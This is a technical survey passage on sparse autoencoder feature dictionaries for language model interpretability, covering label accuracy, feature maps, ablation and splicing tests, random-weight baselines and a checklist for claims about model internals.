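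They applied this to a dictionary of a million features from Gemma 2 2B. Among the features they tested, 1,347 had labels scoring at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain the failures, because in a blind comparison people judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

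Only 6% of the well-labelled features did this badly, but the test left out most of the dictionary. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. The test therefore gives no information about rare concepts, which are the main reason for building a large dictionary.

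One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has features for "maths" and "algebra", the SAE can activate fewer features by leaving "maths" off whenever "algebra" is on. The examples that activate the maths feature still fit its label, but the feature does not activate on algebra.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a second cause in TopK dictionaries, which keep only a fixed number of the largest readings. They paraphrased passages and checked which features stayed active. In GPT-2, common features nearly always stayed active. For features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the share that stayed active fell from 65% to 50% when the number of features kept per token rose from 32 to 128. The additional readings are weak and bunched near the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push one out. Adding a training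 term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors in a paraphrase raised sensitivity by about nine percentage points.

These two results are hard to reconcile. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries have lower sensitivity on average (0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features, 0.85 to 0.87 with a million), and that allowing more active features raises it. In the GPT-2 experiments, dictionary size made almost no difference, and allowing more active features lowered the sensitivity of the rarer ones. The GPT-2 dictionaries were much smaller, with at most 12,288 features. It is therefore unclear which settings produce sensitive features.

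### Searching by label

A label can score very well and still be nearly useless for predicting where a feature is active. Suppose that a feature is active on one passage in 1,000. Its label fits 95% of the passages on which it is active and correctly fails to fit 95% of the others. In 100,000 passages, this gives:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
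| Label does not fit | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The label scores 95% on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. But the feature is active on only 95 of the 5,090 passages that fit the label, so the label's precision is about 2%.

A researcher who studies this feature by searching a corpus for passages that fit its label will therefore collect 5,090 passages, and the feature will be inactive on 98% of them. An auditor might instead use the feature to find passages about the labelled concept. This search returns 100 passages, of which 95 are relevant, and misses 4,995 others that fit the label. The feature is good for finding examples of the concept, but when it is inactive, that is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

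Gao and colleagues warned that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become rarer. With the same error rates, the label for a feature active on one passage in 100,000 would have a precision of about 0.02%. They also noted that measuring precision takes a lot of testing. If the label in the table wrongly fitted only 1% of inactive passages, its precision would be just 9%, yet a test with 50 random inactive passages would have a 61% chance of finding no mistake.

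A test is more efficient if it uses inactive passages where mistakes are likely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that takes up to 50 of its inactive passages from places where a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. If a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the label "bridges" might pass a test against random text but fail once the test includes other bridges. In this design, the passages for writing and testing labels also come from separate articles, and two language models test each other's labels.

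The 2% in the example is consistent with the sensitivities of around 0.9 that Tian and colleagues measured, because their new passages closely resemble the originals. A loosely worded label also fits many passages that are unlike the originals. When they added automatic labels to the instructions for GPT-4.1-mini, the features were active on fewer of the new passages, because some labels were too general and led to passages that matched less closely what the feature responds to.

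### Arranging the features

Templeton and colleagues arranged features by the closeness of their decoder directions, measured by cosine similarity:

similarity of features i and j = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity of two features' directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Some of the neighbourhoods found with this measure divide neatly. Around a feature for immunology, for example, there are separate clusters for particular diseases, for vaccines and other techniques, and for legal immunity. The themes around a feature named "inner conflict" have no clear boundaries. One part of the neighbourhood concerns balancing trade-offs, and features for opposing principles and legal conflict are close by. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away. The distances alone can't show whether legal and emotional conflict are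 in the same neighbourhood because Claude represents something they have in common or because people write about them in similar words.

Features can also be related by joint firing, meaning how often they are active together. A simple measure is the number of passages on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. If two features are each active on 1,000 passages out of a million, and 600 of these are the same, the measure is 600/1,400, or 0.43. By chance they would share about one passage. Features with similar directions do not always fire together, and features that fire together do not always have similar directions. Features for London and Paris might have similar directions but rarely be active on the same token, while features for cooking and for quantities might have unrelated directions but often be active together in recipes. Joint firing also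 depends on the corpus, so a collection without recipes would not show the link between cooking and quantities. Neither joint firing nor closeness of direction shows whether one feature affects another, which requires the graphs of causal influence used to explain single answers.

Concept Explorer, a map browser that Marcílio-Jr and Eler described in March 2026, arranges features by how similar their labels are. It picks out a small set of representative features, called landmarks, and shows those first. The user selects a landmark to see the features around it, and can repeat this until they reach the full set. Exploring a region of punctuation features this way led to a rare feature that responds to dashes and list markers.

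The method needs few resources, but errors in the labels carry over to the map. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had GPT-5-mini write the labels from passages in which double angle brackets marked the active token. Several labels describe the brackets. One feature is labelled as responding to command words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another to the word "click", often inside such brackets. GPT-5-mini probably treated the markers as part of the text. Features whose labels contain this mistake will tend to appear near each other on the map, even if they have little in common in the model.

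Other browsers let users check labels while browsing. In *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a user types in a concept, and the program compares it with the feature labels at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B to find the layer that matches best. After choosing a feature, the user can enter new text to see where the feature is active, and turn the feature up to see how the model's output changes. The initial search still depends on wording. Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which could mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention.

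### What flat maps distort

Most browsers show features as dots on a page. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two unavoidably distorts some of the distances between features. For example, four features with mutually perpendicular directions of equal length are all the same distance apart, but at most three points on a flat page can be, so any drawing of the four makes some pairs look closer than others. UMAP, a popular method for making these drawings, is designed mainly to keep each feature near its closest neighbours, but it doesn't always succeed.

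Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, describe two features for music albums in Gemma 2 2B that were nearest neighbours in the full space, though the UMAP drawing obscured this. They recommend starting from a chosen list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and looking only at features whose labels match. They also draw a graph alongside the UMAP picture by covering the features with overlapping balls in the full space, drawing each ball as a node, and linking two nodes if their balls share a feature. One node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

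The two pictures can suggest different hypotheses about the model. In the middle layers, UMAP showed the everyday things in two large clusters, whereas the graph showed many small ones. Someone who saw only the UMAP drawing might have concluded that the model divides everyday things into two kinds. The graph also depends on arbitrary settings, such as the size of the balls, so a claim about clusters from either picture needs to be tested on the original directions.

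Even with a curated list, the search still depends on labels. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", the search matched the word in the label and consistently returned features for Fox News, the television channel, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour.

### Unstable and misleading labels

The interpretation objection, that people read more into a map's entries than the evidence supports, is older than large SAEs. Gao and colleagues take the phrase "illusion of interpretability" from a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues and apply it to labels that are too broad but look convincing when shown with a few examples.

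*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. The labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put their neurons in the top 0.6%. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday".

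They showed how a bad label can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The random passages would almost never mention 2001, so the label would probably get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

SAE features are supposed to be easier to describe than neurons, and Paulo and colleagues found that the features' labels score much higher. But the scores of individual features are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A share below 0.5 counts as poor. The table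 gives the results for detection, the most stable of their four scores.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random choice of passages from one corpus | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model writing the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Choosing different passages from the same corpus can change which features look interpretable, though rewording a label hardly matters. For three of the four scores, the top ten features from two random choices of passages overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human ratings in the earlier work, was unreliable whatever changed.

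Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of dataset matters little. The two findings are compatible, because Paulo and colleagues compared average scores over more than 500 features, and an average can stay steady while individual features change rank. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages barely change. Some of the instability may also come from the small samples. Each corpus had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, and a rare feature may be active only a few times in that much text.

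A high average score for the labels is also not strong evidence that training has found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Van der Ben and colleagues want to keep automatic labels, because causal tests can't yet be run on millions of features. They recommend repeating the scoring with new random passages and reporting how much the results change. This takes little extra work when an argument relies on only a few features, as explanations of a single answer and safety findings usually do.

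### Labels that fail causal tests

A label may describe the texts on which a feature is active without describing what the feature does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether neurons' labels describe what the neurons do. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has for a different year should change the answer to the year after that one. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

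*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes a more demanding test on features from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate an MLP. A language model reads each label and predicts the feature's strength on each token, and these predictions replace the real strengths inside the model being studied. If the labels were complete, that model would work as before. Without a correction to the predicted strengths, its performance suffered even when predictions replaced fewer than 20% of the features. Even with the correction, the result was no better than replacing the MLP's whole output with zeros. The main cause was false positives, which also explain the label's 2% precision in the search example.

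This is strong evidence against treating a label as a substitute for its feature. The features may still be meaningful, because a vague description of a clear feature would fail in the same way. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts on which they are active. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. They had a language model label such features from the changes they cause in the output, and features with poor ordinary labels tended to do slightly better with this method. A map could therefore carry two labels for each feature, one for when it is active and one for what it does.

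### Concepts without a name

The labelling procedure assumes that every understandable feature has a short description in words. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reject this assumption in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In their test, a person sees five passages, four on which a feature is active and one on which it isn't, and picks the odd one out. Over 56 features of a small model, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. For about one feature in seven, their accuracy was below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with the human scores at 0.85, so a language model could take people's place in the test on a larger scale.

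The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and 56 features is a small sample. Still, the result is good evidence against the claim that a feature with a bad label must be uninterpretable. It is less helpful for using the map, because nobody can search for a concept that has no name.

A language model can also describe a whole activation freely, without a dictionary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they contain false statements about the text that produced the activation, and more training does not make these less frequent.

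In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) guard against this by checking each proposed name against the activation. Older methods translate an activation into single tokens, so "black hole" may appear only as "black". Their method proposes whole phrases, finds the direction each one has in the model, and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the activation. They tested it on 2,400 prompts that required the model to think of a concept the prompt didn't name. The better of two versions ranked the right concept in the top ten 54.5% of the time, averaged over five models. When they added the right answer to the list of candidates, the success rate was between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and version, so the main difficulty was proposing the right name rather than recognising it.

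### Words for mental states

The label "inner conflict", for example, describes texts about people torn between options, but on a map of Claude, readers can easily take it as describing Claude.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend some use of mental vocabulary. They argue that a feature deserves comparison with a concept if it is sensitive and specific, and if the model uses it to produce its behaviour. This is their reply to a sceptic who objects that any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, so a feature that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge need not be about the bridge, as a person's concept of it is. Some philosophers add that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz think features can meet this condition too,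 because training selects them for a function, which makes it an error for a feature to be active on the wrong thing.

The argument is reasonable for the bridge feature, which has passed all three kinds of test. Few other features have been tested this way, so the argument doesn't show that most entries on a map are concepts in this sense. It also supports only the claim that Claude has a concept of something. Claude could have a concept of inner conflict without being in conflict, and steering wouldn't show that it was. When Templeton and colleagues turned the bridge feature up to ten times its maximum, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. If turning up "inner conflict" made Claude write that it felt torn, that would be equally weak evidence of actual conflict.

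## Checking that the map matches the model

Accurate labels don't show whether the model uses the features. To test this, researchers compare an SAE's reconstructions with the original activations, run the model on the reconstructions, change individual features and measure the effect on the output, and repeat their measurements with random weights. A map can pass any one of these checks and still misrepresent the model.

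### How much of the activation the map explains

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) defines as

FVU = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

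Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) and a particular text has the activation (6, 4). The denominator of the FVU is then 4² + 3² = 25. If the SAE returns either (6, 2) or (4, 4), the squared error is 4 and the FVU is 4/25 = 0.16. But if the later layers use only the first number, returning (6, 2) doesn't affect them, while returning (4, 4) halves that number's distance from its average.

A low FVU also doesn't mean that the SAE has found the right features. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The activation (1.4, 0.2) is then both 1.4 times (1, 0) plus 0.2 times (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) plus (0.8, −0.6). Both reconstructions use two features and have an FVU of zero, but they have no features in common. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, a second encoder can activate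 different features and still meet the same limit on the error.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features by training them on artificial activations. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and the SAEs' dictionary size and sparsity matched these numbers. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

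The features in this experiment were independent of one another, unlike those in real models, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to actual maps. But the experiment shows that explaining 70% of the variance doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the model's features.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

Splicing tests whether the reconstruction keeps what the later layers need. The researcher replaces the activation at one layer with x̂, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the predictions with the original ones. One comparison uses the next-token loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Another uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which covers all possible next tokens:

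KL = sum over tokens of p(token) · log₂( p(token) / q(token) )

where p is the original model's probability and q is the probability after splicing. The two can disagree, as in this invented example, where the text continues with "bridge":

| Next token | Original model | After splicing |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| park | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| prison | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The loss is 1 bit in both cases, so by that measure splicing did no damage. The KL divergence is 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 bits, because the model now predicts a prison where it used to predict a park.

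Researchers often report the rise in loss as a share of the rise they get by replacing the activation with zeros. This can make a map look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 3 bits, splicing raises it to 3.5, and zeros raise it to 15.5, about the loss from guessing randomly among 50,000 tokens. By this measure the SAE has lost only 4%, but the half-bit rise means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 29%.

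Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, used splicing to put an upper limit on a model's true loss. The limit is the sum of the spliced model's loss, the average change that splicing causes, an allowance for new texts that need features absent from a calibration sample, and margins for sampling error. If it is below the loss of uniform guessing, they count the SAE as keeping enough information for us to learn something about the model from it. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all passed this test, but it is an easy one.

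Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's comparison of layers is more informative. In Llama 3 8B, splicing worked much better at later layers than at early and middle ones, partly because the SAEs reconstructed later layers more accurately and partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the errors. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. A good splicing result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about another. Some of the damage may come from the test itself, because they kept only the largest k features in every SAE, including SAEs trained with a different rule.

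A more basic limit is that splicing uses only the sum of the features. The two ways of writing (1.4, 0.2) therefore produce identical spliced models, so no splicing test could distinguish them.

### What the map leaves out

The SAE's error, e = x − x̂, is the part of an activation x that its reconstruction x̂ misses. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this error has structure by looking for a fixed linear rule that predicts it from the activation.

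If the dictionary is missing a feature, the error should be a linear function of the activation. Suppose the SAE has an entry for (1, 0) but none for (0, 1). It rebuilds (3, 2) as (3, 0), so the error is (0, 2). For every activation, the error keeps the second number and replaces the first with zero, which is a linear operation. Other mistakes don't follow a linear rule. For example, if the SAE sets weak readings to zero, the error grows with the reading up to the threshold and then drops to zero.

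In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, linear rules predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and large dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones. At the middle layers of Gemma 2, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are in the linear part. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries won't remove the nonlinear part.

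The nonlinear part seems slightly harder to break into features. An SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained and had labels that scored about five percentage points lower than those of an SAE trained on the linear part, which left 54% unexplained. At some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little with larger dictionaries.

Engels and colleagues tested how much the model's behaviour depends on each part of the SAE's error by adding the parts back to the reconstruction, one at a time, during splicing. Each part lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the error is not harmless noise. It may not be unusually important either. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee had found SAE errors to be more damaging than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAEs were missing something special. Other researchers later used a different baseline,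 changing the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the errors no longer looked worse by comparison.

What an SAE misses depends partly on the text it was trained on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that the linear part of the error contains features that a more specialised dictionary would have room for. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied SAEs trained on web text to computer code and found that they missed useful structure, most clearly in the whitespace. Programmers use indentation to mark which lines belong together, so an auditor using such a map to study how a model handles code could miss something the model needs.

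### Switching features off and turning them up

To ablate a feature, a researcher could set its strength to zero and pass the new reconstruction to the model. But the output would then also change because of everything else the SAE failed to rebuild. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) avoids this by adding the original error back. Since x = x̂ + e, the result is

x′ = x − fᵢ·dᵢ

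where fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ its decoder direction. Everything else in the activation stays as it was.

The clearest predictions come from features that respond to a single word. Switching one off should make the model less likely to produce that word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this at 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. For comparison, they switched off other features of similar strength from the same dictionaries. At 178 layers, switching off the single-word features lowered the score for their word significantly more than switching off the comparison features did.

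Most of the effects were small. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. For features that respond to numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds of the token by about 41% if the other scores stay the same. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, about half of the total, the average drop was 0.06, which reduces the odds by about 6%.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found much larger effects by testing each feature on the text that activates it most. They used the model's weights to work out which tokens each feature's direction should promote, and kept features whose tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Removing one of these features changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for removing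 a comparison feature. Only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 met their criteria, so the result doesn't cover the rest.

Both tests are partly circular. If a feature's direction points towards the model's output direction for "ice", removing the feature lowers the score for "ice" by arithmetic alone, especially near the last layer. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing their features with others that were equally aligned with a word, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. This is reassuring, but predicting a word is much simpler than most of what people want to explain with a map.

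Tests on whole tasks are more convincing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* looks at tasks in which a model must infer a pattern from examples in the prompt. On one task, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine equally active random features left it at 93.6% on average. The size of the drop varied a lot with the task and the type of sparse autoencoder, and the smallest was 4.3 percentage points.

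*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 of 16,384 SAE features, chosen using both their closeness to the direction and a gradient-based estimate of their effect, changed it on 12.1%. Removing the 16 features closest to the direction changed it on only 6.8%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%. Someone who picks features from a map by closeness alone may therefore miss the ones that most affect the model's answers.

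A feature may be involved in a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect. *From Correlation to Cause* studied sentences in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people is receiving something. Removing a feature for one name reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average, with almost no effect on other names. But after removing 15 such features at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that several features may carry the same information, and that a model can often recover information lost at one token from another token. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was connected with.

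They therefore steered features up and down instead, and trusted an effect only if it appeared both when the model always chose its most likely token and when it sampled at random. But steering has weaknesses too. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding a direction may produce a behaviour while bypassing the computation that would normally activate the feature. Steering can also create activations that never occur in ordinary use, as it almost certainly did when the Golden Gate Bridge feature was turned up to ten times its maximum. That experiment shows that the direction can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not how much Claude relies on it when someone asks how to get around San Francisco.

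*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that steering with SAE features is too brittle for debugging and that causal interpretations often can't be falsified. This criticism is fair if a researcher steers a feature and then looks for a story that fits the output. It is weaker if the researcher writes down beforehand what should change and what should stay the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how specific a feature's effect is by dividing its effect on its target by its effect on everything else. If removing a bridge feature lowers the score for "bridge" by 2 and the scores of unrelated tokens by 0.1, the ratio is 20. A ratio near 1 means that removing the feature caused general damage.

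### Repeating the measurements with random weights

A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so a map of it serves as a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of SAE on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of it. One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. Another kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was Pythia before its first training step. They trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens, using TopK with 32 active features.

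For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked passages. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version did better in the smallest. Explained variance was also often similar between the two versions. Heap and colleagues could not use splicing to compare them, because a random model predicts so badly that its loss is high with or without the SAE.

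A random network can produce readable features because its input is already structured. Suppose that two words are present, with strengths z₁ and z₂ and directions d₁ and d₂. If a layer multiplies the activation by a random matrix W, the result is

W·(z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂) = z₁·(W·d₁) + z₂·(W·d₂)

The directions have changed, but there are still two of them, with the same strengths. An SAE can learn the new directions and detect which words are present. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps kept this structure too, and may even have strengthened it. When they replaced each word's embedding in the trained Pythia with fresh noise every time the word appeared, label scores fell to about chance.

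Heap and colleagues did find that the trained and random models differed on one measurement, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, they still tended to respond to only one or a few. They conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation, and recommend routine comparisons with random models. They explicitly do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

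Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed either the decoder directions or the encoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

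| SAE | Explained variance | Recognising a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, an automatic search picks a set of features, and the researchers copy their strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Poor dictionaries may do well on this test because the search has 73,728 directions to choose from and can probably find a combination that works.

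Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The table supports that conclusion, but it is less damning for trained SAEs than their summary that the baselines "match" them. The best baseline is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was perpendicular to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAEs with completely random decoders or encoders did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Over three training runs per setting, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two-thirds of the comparisons on the other two tests.

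A random control can also change a study's conclusion. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the changes that further training on example answers makes inside a model. The signal was far larger than the differences between repeated training runs, but a dictionary of random directions with the same size and sparsity also detected it. The paper therefore doesn't count the detection as evidence about SAE features, though it tried only one random dictionary.

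Good methods can pass controls that use untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts directly in activations, without an SAE. None of 175 candidates reached the threshold for a discoverable concept in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, but 11 did in untrained Mistral 7B.

### The faithfulness objection

The faithfulness objection is that a map can have readable labels and reconstruct activations well, yet describe the text rather than the model's computation. Text is sparse because any passage mentions only a few of the things it could mention, and activations carry this structure even in a network that has learned nothing. An SAE is trained to find sparse structure, and another language model then labels the resulting features based on the text. Readable features and good reconstructions would therefore appear whether or not the model computes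 with those features, so they are not evidence that it does.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) adds a reason to expect the wrong features in some cases. Suppose that reasoning involves activity in many directions and usually comes with a few stock words, such as "therefore". The sparsity penalty favours representing the words with one feature over representing the reasoning with many. A feature that is active on reasoning texts may then respond only to the words. This argument relies on a simplified mathematical model, but if the mistake occurs, checking labels against ordinary reasoning texts would not reveal it, because those texts usually contain the same words.

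The objection is right about labels and reconstruction, as the random Pythia models show, but the ablation results indicate that at least some features lie along directions the model uses. Removing the truth-related features changed the model's answers 17 times as often as removing random features. In another test, removing nine features ruined the model's performance on a task, while removing nine equally active ones did not. Neither result would be expected if the features only described the text.

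Even these results don't show that the dictionary divides the activation the way the model does. An ablation changes the activation, and the later layers respond to that change however the direction got into the dictionary. That is why the nearly random decoders could score as well as trained ones at editing facts. The result also depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues removed a word's feature and checked whether the word kept roughly the same rank among the model's candidates at the same layer. It did for 96–98% of features in Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, but for only 62–71% in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2. Some of this gap may come from the models, but two types of SAE trained on the same Gemma models also gave different results for the same words.

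The objection therefore holds for a map as a whole, except for the few features that have passed a controlled causal test. Cho and colleagues analysed 3.9 million features, and their ablation-based comparison of word types covers about 27,000 of them, or 0.7%.

### The minimum to ask for

For a claim about how a model works, as opposed to an alarm that only has to recognise a topic, a reader should ask for at least the following:

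- The FVU and the average number of active features, measured on the kind of text the claim is about. Figures for general web text may not hold for code or medical notes.
- The rise in loss and the KL divergence after splicing at the layer in question, in bits and not only as a share of the damage done by zeros.
- An ablation of each feature the claim relies on, with the reconstruction error left in place. The researchers should have written down the expected effect in advance, measured the effect on other outputs, and compared the feature with equally active ones. If nothing changes, they should remove related features together, at several tokens, before deciding that the feature doesn't matter.
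- The same analysis with a random dictionary and, if the claim is about what the model has learned, on a copy of the model with random weights.
- A repeat with a second, separately trained SAE, because two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features.

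## Testing hypotheses about the shape of the concept space

A controlled ablation is evidence about one direction in a model. Claims about how the model arranges its concepts, for example in families or in a tree, involve thousands of directions at once, and researchers have tested very few of those individually. They can still test the arrangement itself, in five steps:

1. State the hypothesis in a form that could be false. "Related concepts are close together" is too vague until someone defines "related" without referring to closeness.
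2. Derive a measurement that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false.
3. Choose a null baseline, which is the same measurement on data that lack the supposed structure but are otherwise as similar as possible.
4. Rule out other causes. The structure may already be present in the text, or the mapping method may create it.
5. Repeat the test on other models, and on other maps of the same model.

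In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure at three scales in the concept space of Gemma 2 2B. Their tests show how much conclusions about structure depend on the choice of baseline and on checking for other causes.

### Small scale: parallelograms

Suppose that Gemma has a single direction leading from a country to its capital. The step from Austria to Vienna should then match the step from Switzerland to Bern:

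Vienna − Austria ≈ Bern − Switzerland

The four points form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the two steps have the same direction but different lengths. Li and colleagues computed the differences between pairs of feature directions and grouped similar differences. If the hypothesis is right, each group should correspond to one relation, such as "capital of".

The researchers found mostly noise. To learn why, they examined ordinary activations in an early layer instead of SAE features, using pairs of words that others had already sorted by relation. Even these pairs were typically far from forming parallelograms. The differences between the paired words' activations varied most along an axis that mainly reflected word length.

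To illustrate the problem, suppose that going from a country to its capital always adds 3 to one number in the activation, and that another is the letter count of the name. Austria to Vienna is then a step of (3, −1), and Switzerland to Bern is a step of (3, −7). These steps point 48 degrees apart, but they would be identical if the letter count were removed.

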